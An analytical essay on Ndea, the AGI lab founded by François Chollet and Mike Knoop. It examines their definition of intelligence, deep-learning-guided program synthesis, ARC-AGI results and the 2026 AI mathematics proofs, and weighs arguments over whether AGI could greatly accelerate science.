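# Ndea's goal of building AGI to speed up scientific discovery

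## What Ndea is and what it says AGI is for

Ndea is a small artificial intelligence research lab that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 and announced on 15 January 2025. They want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then use it to make science advance much faster. They define AGI as a system that can learn arbitrary new tasks at least as efficiently as a person can, whereas most people who use the term mean a system that already performs most tasks as well as a person. Much of what they claim for Ndea depends on that difference.

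Chollet worked at Google for about ten years and is best known for Keras, a free software library for building neural networks, as The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* reported at the launch. Knoop co-founded Zapier, whose software connects other companies' applications and automates work between them. According to SiliconANGLE's *François Chollet reveals he's leading a new startup* (2025), Knoop stepped down as Zapier's head of AI to work on Ndea but stayed on Zapier's board.

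The two were already working together on ARC Prize, a million-dollar competition they launched in 2024 for AI systems that could solve ARC-AGI. Chollet had devised ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles, to test how well a system copes with something it has not seen before. They turned the competition into a nonprofit foundation the week before they announced Ndea, according to McKay's *François Chollet Launches Ndea, a New AI Lab Focused on AGI*. Ndea's founders are therefore also behind the best-known test of the ability the company is trying to build, which is worth remembering when either comments on other labs' results on it.

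Ndea is tiny by the standards of the field. Y Combinator, a startup investor and training programme, lists a team of 15 in its online profile, *Ndea*, while OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands. The profile places the company in the Winter 2026 batch, about a year after its public launch. SiliconANGLE could not establish at the launch whether Ndea had raised any money.

Ndea does not appear to have published any research results. Its main public output is a podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, in which a staff member interviews researchers about their papers. Most of the guests work at universities or at Microsoft. One guest, Céline Hocquette, is on Ndea's technical staff, but the paper she discusses grew out of her earlier work at Imperial College London and Oxford. Ndea's founding statement contains no safety policy.

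### Deep learning, program synthesis and ARC-AGI

The founders base their case on a contrast between two ways a machine can learn from data. One is deep learning, which underlies nearly all of today's AI products. It trains a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and the training software adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions of this process, called gradient descent, the network's outputs fit the data.

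A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained this way on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Their makers add further training, much of it on problems with answers that a computer can check.

Ndea defines program synthesis as "automatically generating code that satisfies a specification". In the cases that interest the lab, the specification is a handful of examples. Suppose the list 4, 1, 3 should become 8, 6, 2, and the list 5, 2 should become 10, 4. A synthesis system tries combinations of simple operations until it finds one that reproduces both examples. Here, the program doubles every number and then sorts the results from largest to smallest. It works on lists of any length and numbers of any size. A neural network trained on the same task with small numbers might well go wrong on very large ones, because it has fitted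 a curve to the range its examples covered. It would also need far more than two examples.

The program has to be short. A long one could store each example next to its answer, which would reproduce the data perfectly but be useless for anything new. A short program has no room for that, so if it fits the data, it has probably captured the rule behind it.

Finding the right program is hard because the number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length. A language with 40 basic operations has about 100 million programs that are five operations long, and a computer that tests a million a second can get through them in under two minutes. At ten operations there are about ten thousand trillion, and the same computer would need over 300 years. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, a 2025 review of the field, identifies this growth as the primary obstacle in classical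 program synthesis.

Ndea proposes to get around this by letting deep learning guide the search, an idea older than the lab. In *DeepCoder* (2016), Balog and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate from the examples which operations the answer was likely to contain. The search then tried the most likely operations first and added others only if those failed. If such a network narrows 40 operations down to the right eight, the number of possible five-step programs falls from 100 million to about 33,000. According to the 2025 review, early guidance of this sort made search roughly ten times faster. That gain is small compared with the 40-fold increase in possible programs from each added step. Better guidance would have to reduce the search much more for long programs than for short ones.

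*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a search system that uses no neural network. The system looks for programs that compress the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's benchmark, for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's best purely neural entry, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger report is better than either system scored alone. This modestly supports Ndea's view that search and neural networks belong together, but the evidence comes from puzzles whose format suits short programs unusually well.

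In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might fill every closed shape with yellow or move every object to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system cannot get far by remembering old answers. Other benchmarks test expert knowledge, but Knoop and Chollet (2025), in *ARC Prize Foundation*, explain that theirs focuses on things that are "easy/fast for humans, but hard/slow for AI". ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by experimenting.

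Chollet has never treated passing ARC-AGI as proof of AGI. Nine days before the launch, he wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that solving ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" (an ability to handle unfamiliar problems that goes beyond memorised skill) but gives little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence. By then, OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with more computing power, according to The Decoder. High scores on the newer version, ARC-AGI-3, also came quickly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during the test, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

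### The founding statement

In the statement launching Ndea, Chollet and Knoop write that humanity owes its rise to ingenuity as well as biological evolution, and that it has accumulated knowledge and technology for ten thousand generations. They credit science with helping people overcome famine, plague and widespread illiteracy. Their central claim, which Y Combinator also publishes, is that faster scientific progress now "hinges on one factor: AI capable of independent invention and discovery".

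Ndea's founders think present-day AI cannot supply this. Ndea describes deep learning as impressive and economically valuable but unable to learn and adapt efficiently. The company argues that it does well on known tasks and fails on open-ended ones because it can only reproduce the knowledge, programs and abstractions in its training data. The founders compare deep learning to the Wizard of Oz, with the human intelligence that produced the data behind the curtain. They want computers that "can pose problems and explore new territory, not just apply known solutions". This is roughly what Ndea means by invention, and the founders suggest that machines capable of it could compress a century of scientific progress into fifty years, or perhaps ten.

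Ndea's proposed remedy is to merge deep learning and program synthesis. The company's name, "idea" with an n, refers to this merger by alluding to two Greek words, *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning). The founders write that every frontier lab (the companies that build the most capable models) is starting to explore program synthesis, but that most regard it as a small component of AGI, while Ndea gives it equal weight with deep learning. They compare the state of program synthesis in 2025 to that of deep learning around 2012, when neural networks had just begun to win image-recognition contests by wide margins. The comparison is hopeful, since deep learning already had a striking public result in 2012 and Ndea has yet to produce one.

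The emphasis has shifted since the launch. In April 2026 Ndea quoted Chollet as saying that the lab was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", with a method he calls symbolic descent. Two months earlier it had advertised for people with deep learning experience to help guide its program search, so the alternative evidently still includes neural networks.

Ndea's founders call building AGI a monumental undertaking, but say their mission is bigger. They say they are creating a "factory for rapid scientific advancement" that will invent and commercialize "N ideas". Some of these would be in existing fields, and the founders list self-driving vehicles, drug discovery, sustainable energy, robotics and space exploration. They are more excited about unknown fields and discoveries that nobody can yet imagine. At the launch, SiliconANGLE reported, Knoop said he hoped to "metaphorically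 time-travel into the future" and find things that would otherwise take decades or even centuries to appear.

The founders do not say which field the factory would enter first, who would run its experiments, or how a lab of this size would bring a drug or a power source to market. Perhaps a launch announcement can't be expected to cover this, but the commercial half of the plan has much less support than the technical half, which at least names a method and gives a reason to expect results from it.

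Ndea puts its chance of success as "low, but not zero", and Chollet wrote in his own announcement of a "small but real chance" of a breakthrough. Ndea justifies trying anyway by saying that "the world deserves every possible direct, unique attempt to build AGI". This is an argument for variety. If nearly all the money and talent in a field follows one approach, another can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, provided the payoff is large enough and the main approach might stall.

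### The pitch as an argument

The founders do not set out their reasoning in steps, but it comes down to four premises.

1. AGI is the ability to learn new things as efficiently as a person does.
2. A system with that ability will be able to invent: it will pose new problems and find solutions that nobody taught it.
3. What limits the speed of science is the supply of invention, so machines that invent would make science go much faster.
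4. LLMs alone will not get there, so somebody has to develop a different method.

Premise 1 is a definition, so it cannot be false in the way the others can. Chollet gives a related definition on his personal website, where he equates general intelligence with "autonomous abstraction", the ability to form useful general concepts without help. The choice of definition still affects which systems count as AGI. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society pointed out. Someone who counts the tasks a model can already do might agree with them. Under Ndea's definition that count is not enough to decide the question, because a system could have acquired each skill through an enormous amount of training.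 One would also need to know how much experience the system needs to learn a new skill.

The founders give premise 2 less support than their plan needs. In their statement, they argue that an AI that cannot adapt efficiently will stay within the limits of what people teach it. If they are right, invention requires efficient learning. But the plan also requires that a system that learns efficiently will go on to invent, and the statement contains no separate argument for that.

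Premise 3 is the boldest as worded, because of the phrase "one factor". Cutting a hundred years to ten requires that nothing else in the process delay progress for long once the ideas arrive. The milder claim that more invention would help science is hard to dispute, but it would not justify expecting a speed-up that large.

Premise 4 is somewhat different from the others, because the hope of faster science would survive without it. If LLMs turned out to be capable of invention, that hope might even come true sooner, but Ndea would lose its main reason to exist. Even if LLMs do fall short, Ndea's method could too, and by the founders' own odds it probably will.

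## Does efficient learning lead to invention?

The definition behind premise 1 comes from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, with respect to its "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty" (as quoted by ARC Prize). Priors are whatever the system knows before it starts learning, including anything its designers wrote into it. Experience is the data or practice it gets. Generalization difficulty is how much the system has to work out that its experience doesn't cover.

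Leaving out some weights, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The overall score is an average over all the tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. A third program might need no practice because its designers built in the winning strategy, but that strategy counts as a prior, which lowers the program's score too.

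Chollet defines these quantities through the lengths of the shortest programs that solve each task. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system. ARC-AGI is a rough substitute. Its puzzles require only basic concepts such as objects, counting and movement, and each comes with a few examples. But the score doesn't account for what a model learned in training, so a high score is good evidence of efficiency only if one also knows how the system achieved it.

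ARC Prize contrasts Chollet's definition with what it calls the consensus one, "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work". It considers this a useful goal but a poor measure of intelligence, since developers can raise a system's skill by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge. In his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet gives chess as an example. The AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed it as a goal for the field in the 1970s because playing well seemed to require reasoning, memory and study. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its methods had little use outside similar board games.

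A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that needed a million examples of every task might still automate most of the economy if somebody paid for the examples, while one that learned as fast as a bright teenager might be unable to do any job on its first day. Anyone worried about wages has good reason to care more about automation. Ndea cares about learning efficiency because there are no training examples of a discovery that nobody has made.

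A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is all people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is one manifestation of it. That seems right, and premise 1 needs little more. But it would be a mistake to include curiosity or good judgement about research in the meaning of "intelligence" and then expect a system to have them because it learns efficiently.

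### The shortest program that explains the data

Ndea plans to achieve such efficiency by replacing the neural network's fitted curve with the shortest symbolic program that explains the data. Chollet described this plan in March 2026 on Y Combinator's Lightcone podcast, in the episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*.

For example, a system might see the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 and have to continue the series. Many neural networks build their curves out of straight segments, and one of these might join the five points with straight lines and extend the last one. It does well between the points. Halfway between the second and third, it gives 6.5, where the rule n² gives 6.25. Its predictions get much worse well beyond the fifth point, as the table shows. The last column gives the predictions of another formula, n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5), which also fits all five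 numbers exactly because the added product is zero when n is 1 to 5.

| Position | n² | Straight segments | Longer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 34 | 156 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 15,220 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 880 | 8,582,787,280 |

The longer formula is also a program, so using programs doesn't by itself give a reason to prefer n². Chollet's reason is that n² is shorter. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes how Ray Solomonoff turned this old preference for simple explanations into a mathematical theory in the 1960s. In his theory, an ideal learner gives more weight to explanations that can be written as shorter programs.

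Real measurements contain errors, and minimum description length, a version of the idea, allows for them. It adds the length of the program to the length of the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. If someone had misread the fifth number as 26, "n², but add 1 to the fifth" would still be shorter than a complicated formula that matched all five numbers.

The illustration slightly overstates the advantage of program search. Fitting a parabola to the five points would also give 10,000, because the chosen type of curve includes the right rule. The search has a similar advantage if its language includes multiplication, which makes "n times n" very short. In a language that could only add, the rule would take longer to write and to find. The choice of basic operations is therefore a prior, and priors count against a system in Chollet's own formula.

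Symbolic descent is Ndea's method for finding the short program. Gradient descent works because a small change to a parameter makes a small change to the error, which lets the training software calculate which direction reduces the error. A small change to a program can make a large change to its output. For example, changing one symbol in "n × n" to get "n + n" changes the output from 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 to 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Chollet presents symbolic descent as the symbolic equivalent of gradient descent, but Ndea does not appear to have explained publicly what replaces the gradient, which is probably the most important thing to know about the method. In the podcast interview, Chollet put the chance that the approach works at around 10 to 15%.

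Chollet has described two aids to the search in more detail. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he suggests using millions of successful searches to train the neural network that guides the search, so that it narrows the options to a few plausible designs, as a programmer does. He also wants the system to keep a library of program pieces that recur in several solutions, each stored as a single operation that every copy of the system could use. He thinks the core of an AGI might take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge like this.

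A library can greatly shorten the search for a program. With 40 basic operations, the ten-step program would need over 300 years of searching. If the library already holds five of those steps as one operation, the program is only six steps long, and the same computer can try every candidate in about 80 minutes. But if the library holds 1,000 parts and only that one is useful, there are about 120 times as many candidates as there were without a library. The system therefore needs good intuition about which parts to ignore, and better intuition as the library grows. DreamCoder, an earlier research system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, already combined a growing library with a neural guide.

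### AlexNot

The best available evidence on how far symbolic learning can go comes from outside Ndea. Case and Danger built AlexNot without a neural network. It runs an evolutionary search, aided by pattern-matchers for the kind of basic notions ARC-AGI assumes. It can return a range of possible answers with estimates of how likely each one is, and people can read its reasoning.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC, the neural system that won that year's contest, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot was therefore more than 5,000 times cheaper and solved a little over half as large a share, though it was tested on public puzzles and NVARC on private ones. Together, the two systems scored 31.53%, which is 7.5 points above NVARC's contest result. The hidden puzzles may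 have differed between the two runs, so the exact gain is uncertain. Still, combining the systems could only have helped if AlexNot solved some puzzles that NVARC did not.

This supports Ndea's claim that short programs can extract a rule from very few examples. It is weaker evidence about AlexNot's intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the built-in pattern-matchers are priors. The cost figures also measure only computation, not how efficiently AlexNot learns.

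Case and Danger also adapted AlexNot to search for differential equations, which describe how fast something changes. For example, one relates the speed at which a cup of coffee cools to how much hotter it is than the room. Given sparse, noisy measurements, the system recovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. This is closer to science than coloured grids are, and it is the kind of result we would hope for if compression finds real laws.

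It is rediscovery, though. Somebody had already decided which quantities belonged together, and the experimenters knew there was an equation to find and could recognize it. A scientist working on an open question has none of this help. Case and Danger include an example of open-ended invention by AlexNot, but they call it a "cherry-picked anecdote".

### From solving problems to posing them

Automation means doing a task with an existing method. Problem-solving means finding a method for a task that is new to the system. Invention, as Ndea's founders use the word, also includes finding a task worth doing. The Decoder reported that in a 2025 talk, Chollet compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He associated the focus on automation with Marvin Minsky and the focus on new problems with John McCarthy, two founders of AI research. The road comparison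 captures the difference between automation and problem-solving well, but it leaves out how to choose a task worth doing.

ARC-AGI doesn't test whether a system can choose a research problem either. Someone designs each puzzle and knows the answer. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover the goal, but a designer chose it. According to a summary of the 2025 talk, Chollet gave mastering ARC from a blank slate as one of Ndea's first milestones. That would be impressive evidence of efficient learning, but it would not show whether the system could choose a research problem. ARC Prize claims only that general reasoning and the ability to acquire skills and abstractions are "pre-requisites" of an intelligence that can accelerate innovation.

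Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis, which he describes in *Deep Learning with Python*, could support the stronger claim. The hypothesis is that the world looks endlessly varied, but everything in it recombines a fairly small number of basic patterns. In his view, intelligence consists of extracting those patterns from experience and recombining them to deal with something new. If new ideas are new combinations of old ones, a system that is very good at both extracting and recombining patterns should be able to reach ideas that nobody has had.

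However, a system that can reach good ideas also needs a way to identify them, because a search over combinations produces an enormous number of candidates, nearly all useless. In program synthesis, the specification provides this, but a system that is supposed to choose its own problems has no specification until it has chosen a problem.

Perhaps a system could find problems to work on in its own data. A system trying to compress all its data will find places where its best model fits badly, and it could investigate each one. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the difference. A compressing system with the same observations might have flagged Mercury too. It would also have flagged a lot of measurement error, which compresses just as badly, so it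 would need some way to tell a promising anomaly from noise. Still, this is at least a possible mechanism for finding problems, and it fits Ndea's method.

Efficient learning covers only part of what scientists do. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives an example that it would miss. As he tells it, biologists had for years regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes, work that won them a Nobel Prize. They saw that something with a known function could serve a different purpose, though no problem with the existing theory required that step.

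Wolf argues that answering questions and asking them are separate abilities. He was a top student who could predict what would be in the exam, and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He thinks AI companies are training very good students, because their tests consist of hard questions with known answers. One man's career is weak evidence, and he also cites the story that Einstein failed a university entrance exam without mentioning that Einstein was only 16 and did well in mathematics and physics. But the distinction doesn't depend on these anecdotes, and most people who have supervised doctoral students would probably recognize it.

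Wolf was writing about LLMs, but part of his case also applies to Ndea. He told Fortune (2025) that in discovery and art, people usually want the most interesting result, which is seldom the most likely one. An LLM starts out by learning to predict likely text. By Solomonoff's reasoning, a system that looks for the shortest program is also looking for the most likely explanation. It may be much better than an LLM at finding likely explanations, but greater efficiency doesn't by itself make it look for interesting ones.

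A direct test of whether efficient learning leads to invention would be valuable. Wolf suggests giving a model the background to a recent discovery, but not the discovery itself, and seeing whether it starts to generate the right questions. He admits this is difficult when models train on nearly everything people have written. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, but note that it had no official release material when they wrote. If ARC-AGI-4 does test innovation, it will be the first benchmark in the series to bear directly on premise 2.

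### The mathematical results of 2026

LLM-based systems solved three famous problems in mathematics in 2026, so these solutions are the obvious cases for testing Ndea's idea of invention.

In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

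According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a transformation moves points by polynomial formulas and passes a certain test for being reversible near every point, then polynomial formulas can also reverse the whole transformation. By July, people using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

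In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

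These are clearly more than automation, since nobody had a method for the models to repeat. They also meet half of Ndea's description of invention, because the systems found solutions that no one had taught them. They do not meet the other half, because people posed all three problems, and generations of mathematicians had already established that they were worth solving. A long proof does require its author to pose many smaller problems along the way, such as which intermediate result to aim for, which suggests that posing and solving problems are less separate than Wolf makes them sound. But the solver can still judge an intermediate result by whether it helps answer the main question.

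Wolf expected something like this. In his essay he was "quite convinced" that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, but he said this would not count as a paradigm shift. His example of a paradigm shift in mathematics was connecting unrelated fields to open a new area of research. He was less cautious when he wrote that LLMs had not generated new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts and were mostly filling gaps between things people already knew. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as filling a gap in that sense.

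In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want, and that the companies' race to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms the field. Chollet similarly complains that people who aim at a measurable target, such as an AI benchmark, tend to reach it while losing what it stood for.

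The proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No person could absorb it in that form. A 76,000-line version followed five days later. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), confirmed both. Case and Danger hold that understanding is a kind of compression. If so, the shorter version is progress, but a short proof can still leave readers with no idea why the theorem is true.

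The three results also give some reason to doubt the part of premise 2 that looked safer, that invention requires efficient learning. The models behind them learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If solving a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for 167 years counts as even partial invention, then a system can partly invent without learning as efficiently as a person.

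Chollet could answer that the efficiency lies in what the models do while working on a problem. In a passage quoted on Willison's weblog, he described OpenAI's o3 as "a form of deep learning-guided program search", which recombines knowledge by generating and trying out its own reasoning. By that account, the successes support his view that new solutions come from search. But they also weaken Ndea's position somewhat, because other labs' models already search this way.

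A clearer case of invention would be a model posing, without prompting, a question that mathematicians then found worth years of work. Such a question might be hard to recognize at first. When Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, he mentioned that he had stopped looking for a proof after a few brief attempts because he did not need one for his immediate purpose.

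## How much could AGI speed up science?

Ndea's founders hope to fit the next century of scientific progress into 50 years, or perhaps 10. That would make science two or ten times as fast, but they do not explain where either figure comes from. Both depend on premise 3, that a shortage of invention is what holds science back.

People who build LLMs predict similarly large speed-ups. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI will deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects this system to resemble today's LLMs, so the hope of a tenfold speed-up is not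 a reason to prefer Ndea's method.

Unlike Ndea, Amodei gives reasons for his number. He thinks biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. The same few people often make them, which suggests to him that talent is the limit. He also thinks many could have been made sooner. Like Wolf, he cites CRISPR, which biologists had known about for some 25 years before they saw its use in gene editing. But they spent much of that time finding out by experiment what CRISPR does and how its parts work, which weakens the example.

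Amodei is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and scientists often need the result of one before they can design the next. Yet he is open to getting 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which would be at least as fast on average. He thinks of the delay as roughly fixed, so a great many projects could run at the same time.

### Chollet's 2012 essay

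Chollet used to hold the opposite view. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) argued against the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would set off an "intelligence explosion". He argued that science advances at a roughly steady rate even though its resources grow exponentially. He estimated that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet physics progressed no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. The comparison of progress in physics was his impression, but he later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied data to support it.

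His explanation is that the first people in a field take the easy, important discoveries. To illustrate this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries and gave each a random impact and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact within that limit. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

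The three figures do not show the exponential decline that Chollet describes. The second researcher has 39% of the first's impact, while the third has 79% of the second's. At a steady 39%, the third would have managed only about 120. Solving the model approximately on paper gives 816, 338 and 259, close to his results, and implies that total impact grows with the square root of total effort for roughly the first 16 researchers. To keep progress steady under that rule, a field would have to add the same number of researchers each year, not the same percentage. Chollet's simulation therefore adds little support to the case for exponentially rising difficulty, which rests on his reading of history.

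He then applies the idea to an AI that does AI research and builds each discovery into itself. Its rate of progress at discovery number N is

C × K × f_t ÷ (ΔT × f_i^N)

Here ΔT is the time the first discovery takes, and K sets the scale of impact. C is the total impact so far, and f_t measures how much that accumulated knowledge speeds up the work. Each discovery's impact is that of the one before divided by f_i. C therefore levels off while f_i^N keeps growing, so the rate tends to zero.

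For example, let ΔT be one year, K be 10, and f_t and f_i both be 2:

| Discovery | Time taken | Impact | Impact per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 37 days | 2.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 24 days | 1.25 | 19 |
| 5 | 19 days | 0.31 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 18 days | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Progress speeds up fivefold and then collapses, because the AI still needs 18 days for a discovery that is hardly worth making. Chollet acknowledges that progress could be fast at first if enough big discoveries were available.

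The result depends heavily on how Chollet's formula applies f_t, the factor by which each discovery shortens the time to the next. Believers in an explosion assume such a speedup after every discovery, but the formula multiplies the speed by f_t only once, however many discoveries the AI has made. If the gains compounded, the rate would change by f_t ÷ f_i at every step. With f_t at 3 and f_i at 2, it would rise by half each time and never collapse. Progress would then explode or fade depending on whether discoveries speed up research faster than the remaining ones get harder, which only evidence can settle.

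Chollet acknowledged that a fixed pool of discoveries is unrealistic, since the invention of the transistor, for example, opened a new field of possible discoveries. But he argued that such paradigm shifts also come from a limited pool, so exponentially growing effort produces them only at a steady rate. He still advised researchers to look for new paradigms, because their effort would achieve much more there.

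Chollet thought they would need imagination for this. He wrote that "intelligence is just a skill", or more precisely a meta-skill that determines how well someone gains new skills, whereas "imagination is a superpower". That description of intelligence is close to the definition he formalized in 2019, which is the ability Ndea wants to build. In 2012, he thought the world already had an enormous amount of that ability and that relying on it was a poor way for a scientist to make an impact.

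### The effort a compressed century would take

If progress has been steady while effort grew tenfold every 50 years, a century of progress requires effort to grow a hundredfold. The table applies this to Ndea's figures, using Chollet's 2012 assumptions. Chollet has not published this calculation.

| Time for a century of progress | Growth in effort per year | Effort at the start (today = 1) | Effort at the end |
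|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 4.7% | 1 | 100 |
| 50 years | 9.6% | 2 | 200 |
| 10 years | 58% | 10 | 1,000 |

A faster pace takes more effort from the start because the same work has to fit into less time. To go ten times as fast, science would need ten times today's effort immediately, then 58% more every year as discoveries got harder.

Machines might conceivably supply this. Suppose the world has about ten million researchers. A million copies of Amodei's powerful AI, each working ten times as fast as a person, would double the total effort, and at a hundred times human speed they would raise it elevenfold. Either increase would be enough to start on one of Ndea's two schedules. By the end of the ten-year schedule, though, science would need the equivalent of ten billion researchers. Data centres could perhaps provide that much thinking, but providing a thousand times as many telescopes,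 laboratory mice and patients seems much harder.

### The bottleneck argument

Chollet made a similar objection himself. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he argues that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. A more powerful vehicle, for instance, meets more air resistance. In science, researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, and they need ever more expensive equipment because earlier researchers have already done the easy experiments. He also says that the number of published papers measures the resources science consumes, not its progress. He grants that his argument isn't a mathematical proof.

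He had gone further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, where he argued that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence" and that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. This view strongly conflicts with premise 3.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI accepts that science has recently progressed at a roughly steady rate, but blames human bureaucracies. People are slow to share what they know, and every newborn has to learn from scratch, whereas a machine could copy its knowledge. MIRI also points out that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks.

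MIRI uses a thought experiment to test the claim that brainpower doesn't limit AI design. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers to experiment on, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. The number is a guess, but Chollet's position would require the factor to be close to one, which is very hard to believe. MIRI's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play the board game Go far better than any person. It could learn entirely inside a computer because the rules of Go determine who wins. Biologists, however, have to experiment on cells, and those experiments take time.

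AI research is much closer to Go in this respect, so it is the field where Chollet's bottlenecks should matter least. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, estimates that better software alone halves the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every six months. It concludes that these gains are probably growing faster than the number of researchers producing them. If that is right and AI systems took over the research, progress would accelerate even without more computers. In Chollet's formula, this is roughly the case where f_t compounds and exceeds f_i.

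Forethought names two obstacles, limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, but thinks researchers could plausibly work around them. It also cites an analysis of algorithms in general, in which close to half of the types studied had hardly become more efficient over several decades. AI software may therefore be an unusually favourable case even within computing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and highlights how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

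Outsiders cannot easily check how much AI has already sped up research. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the question at Anthropic with unusual access. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations anyway.

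### Chollet's old and new positions

Chollet does not appear to have explained publicly how his earlier arguments fit with Ndea's promise, so any account of how they fit is an inference. The founding statement mentions neither essay, and the note he added to the 2012 essay supports that essay's conclusion.

The easiest way to reconcile Chollet's argument with Ndea's goal is that he was arguing against a runaway explosion, while Ndea promises only a large speed-up. Science could go ten times faster for a decade without running away. In 2012, Chollet allowed that an AI with exponentially growing computing resources could keep up steady progress, or make faster progress if those resources grew fast enough. Ndea's machines could turn computing power into the extra scientific effort his model calls for.

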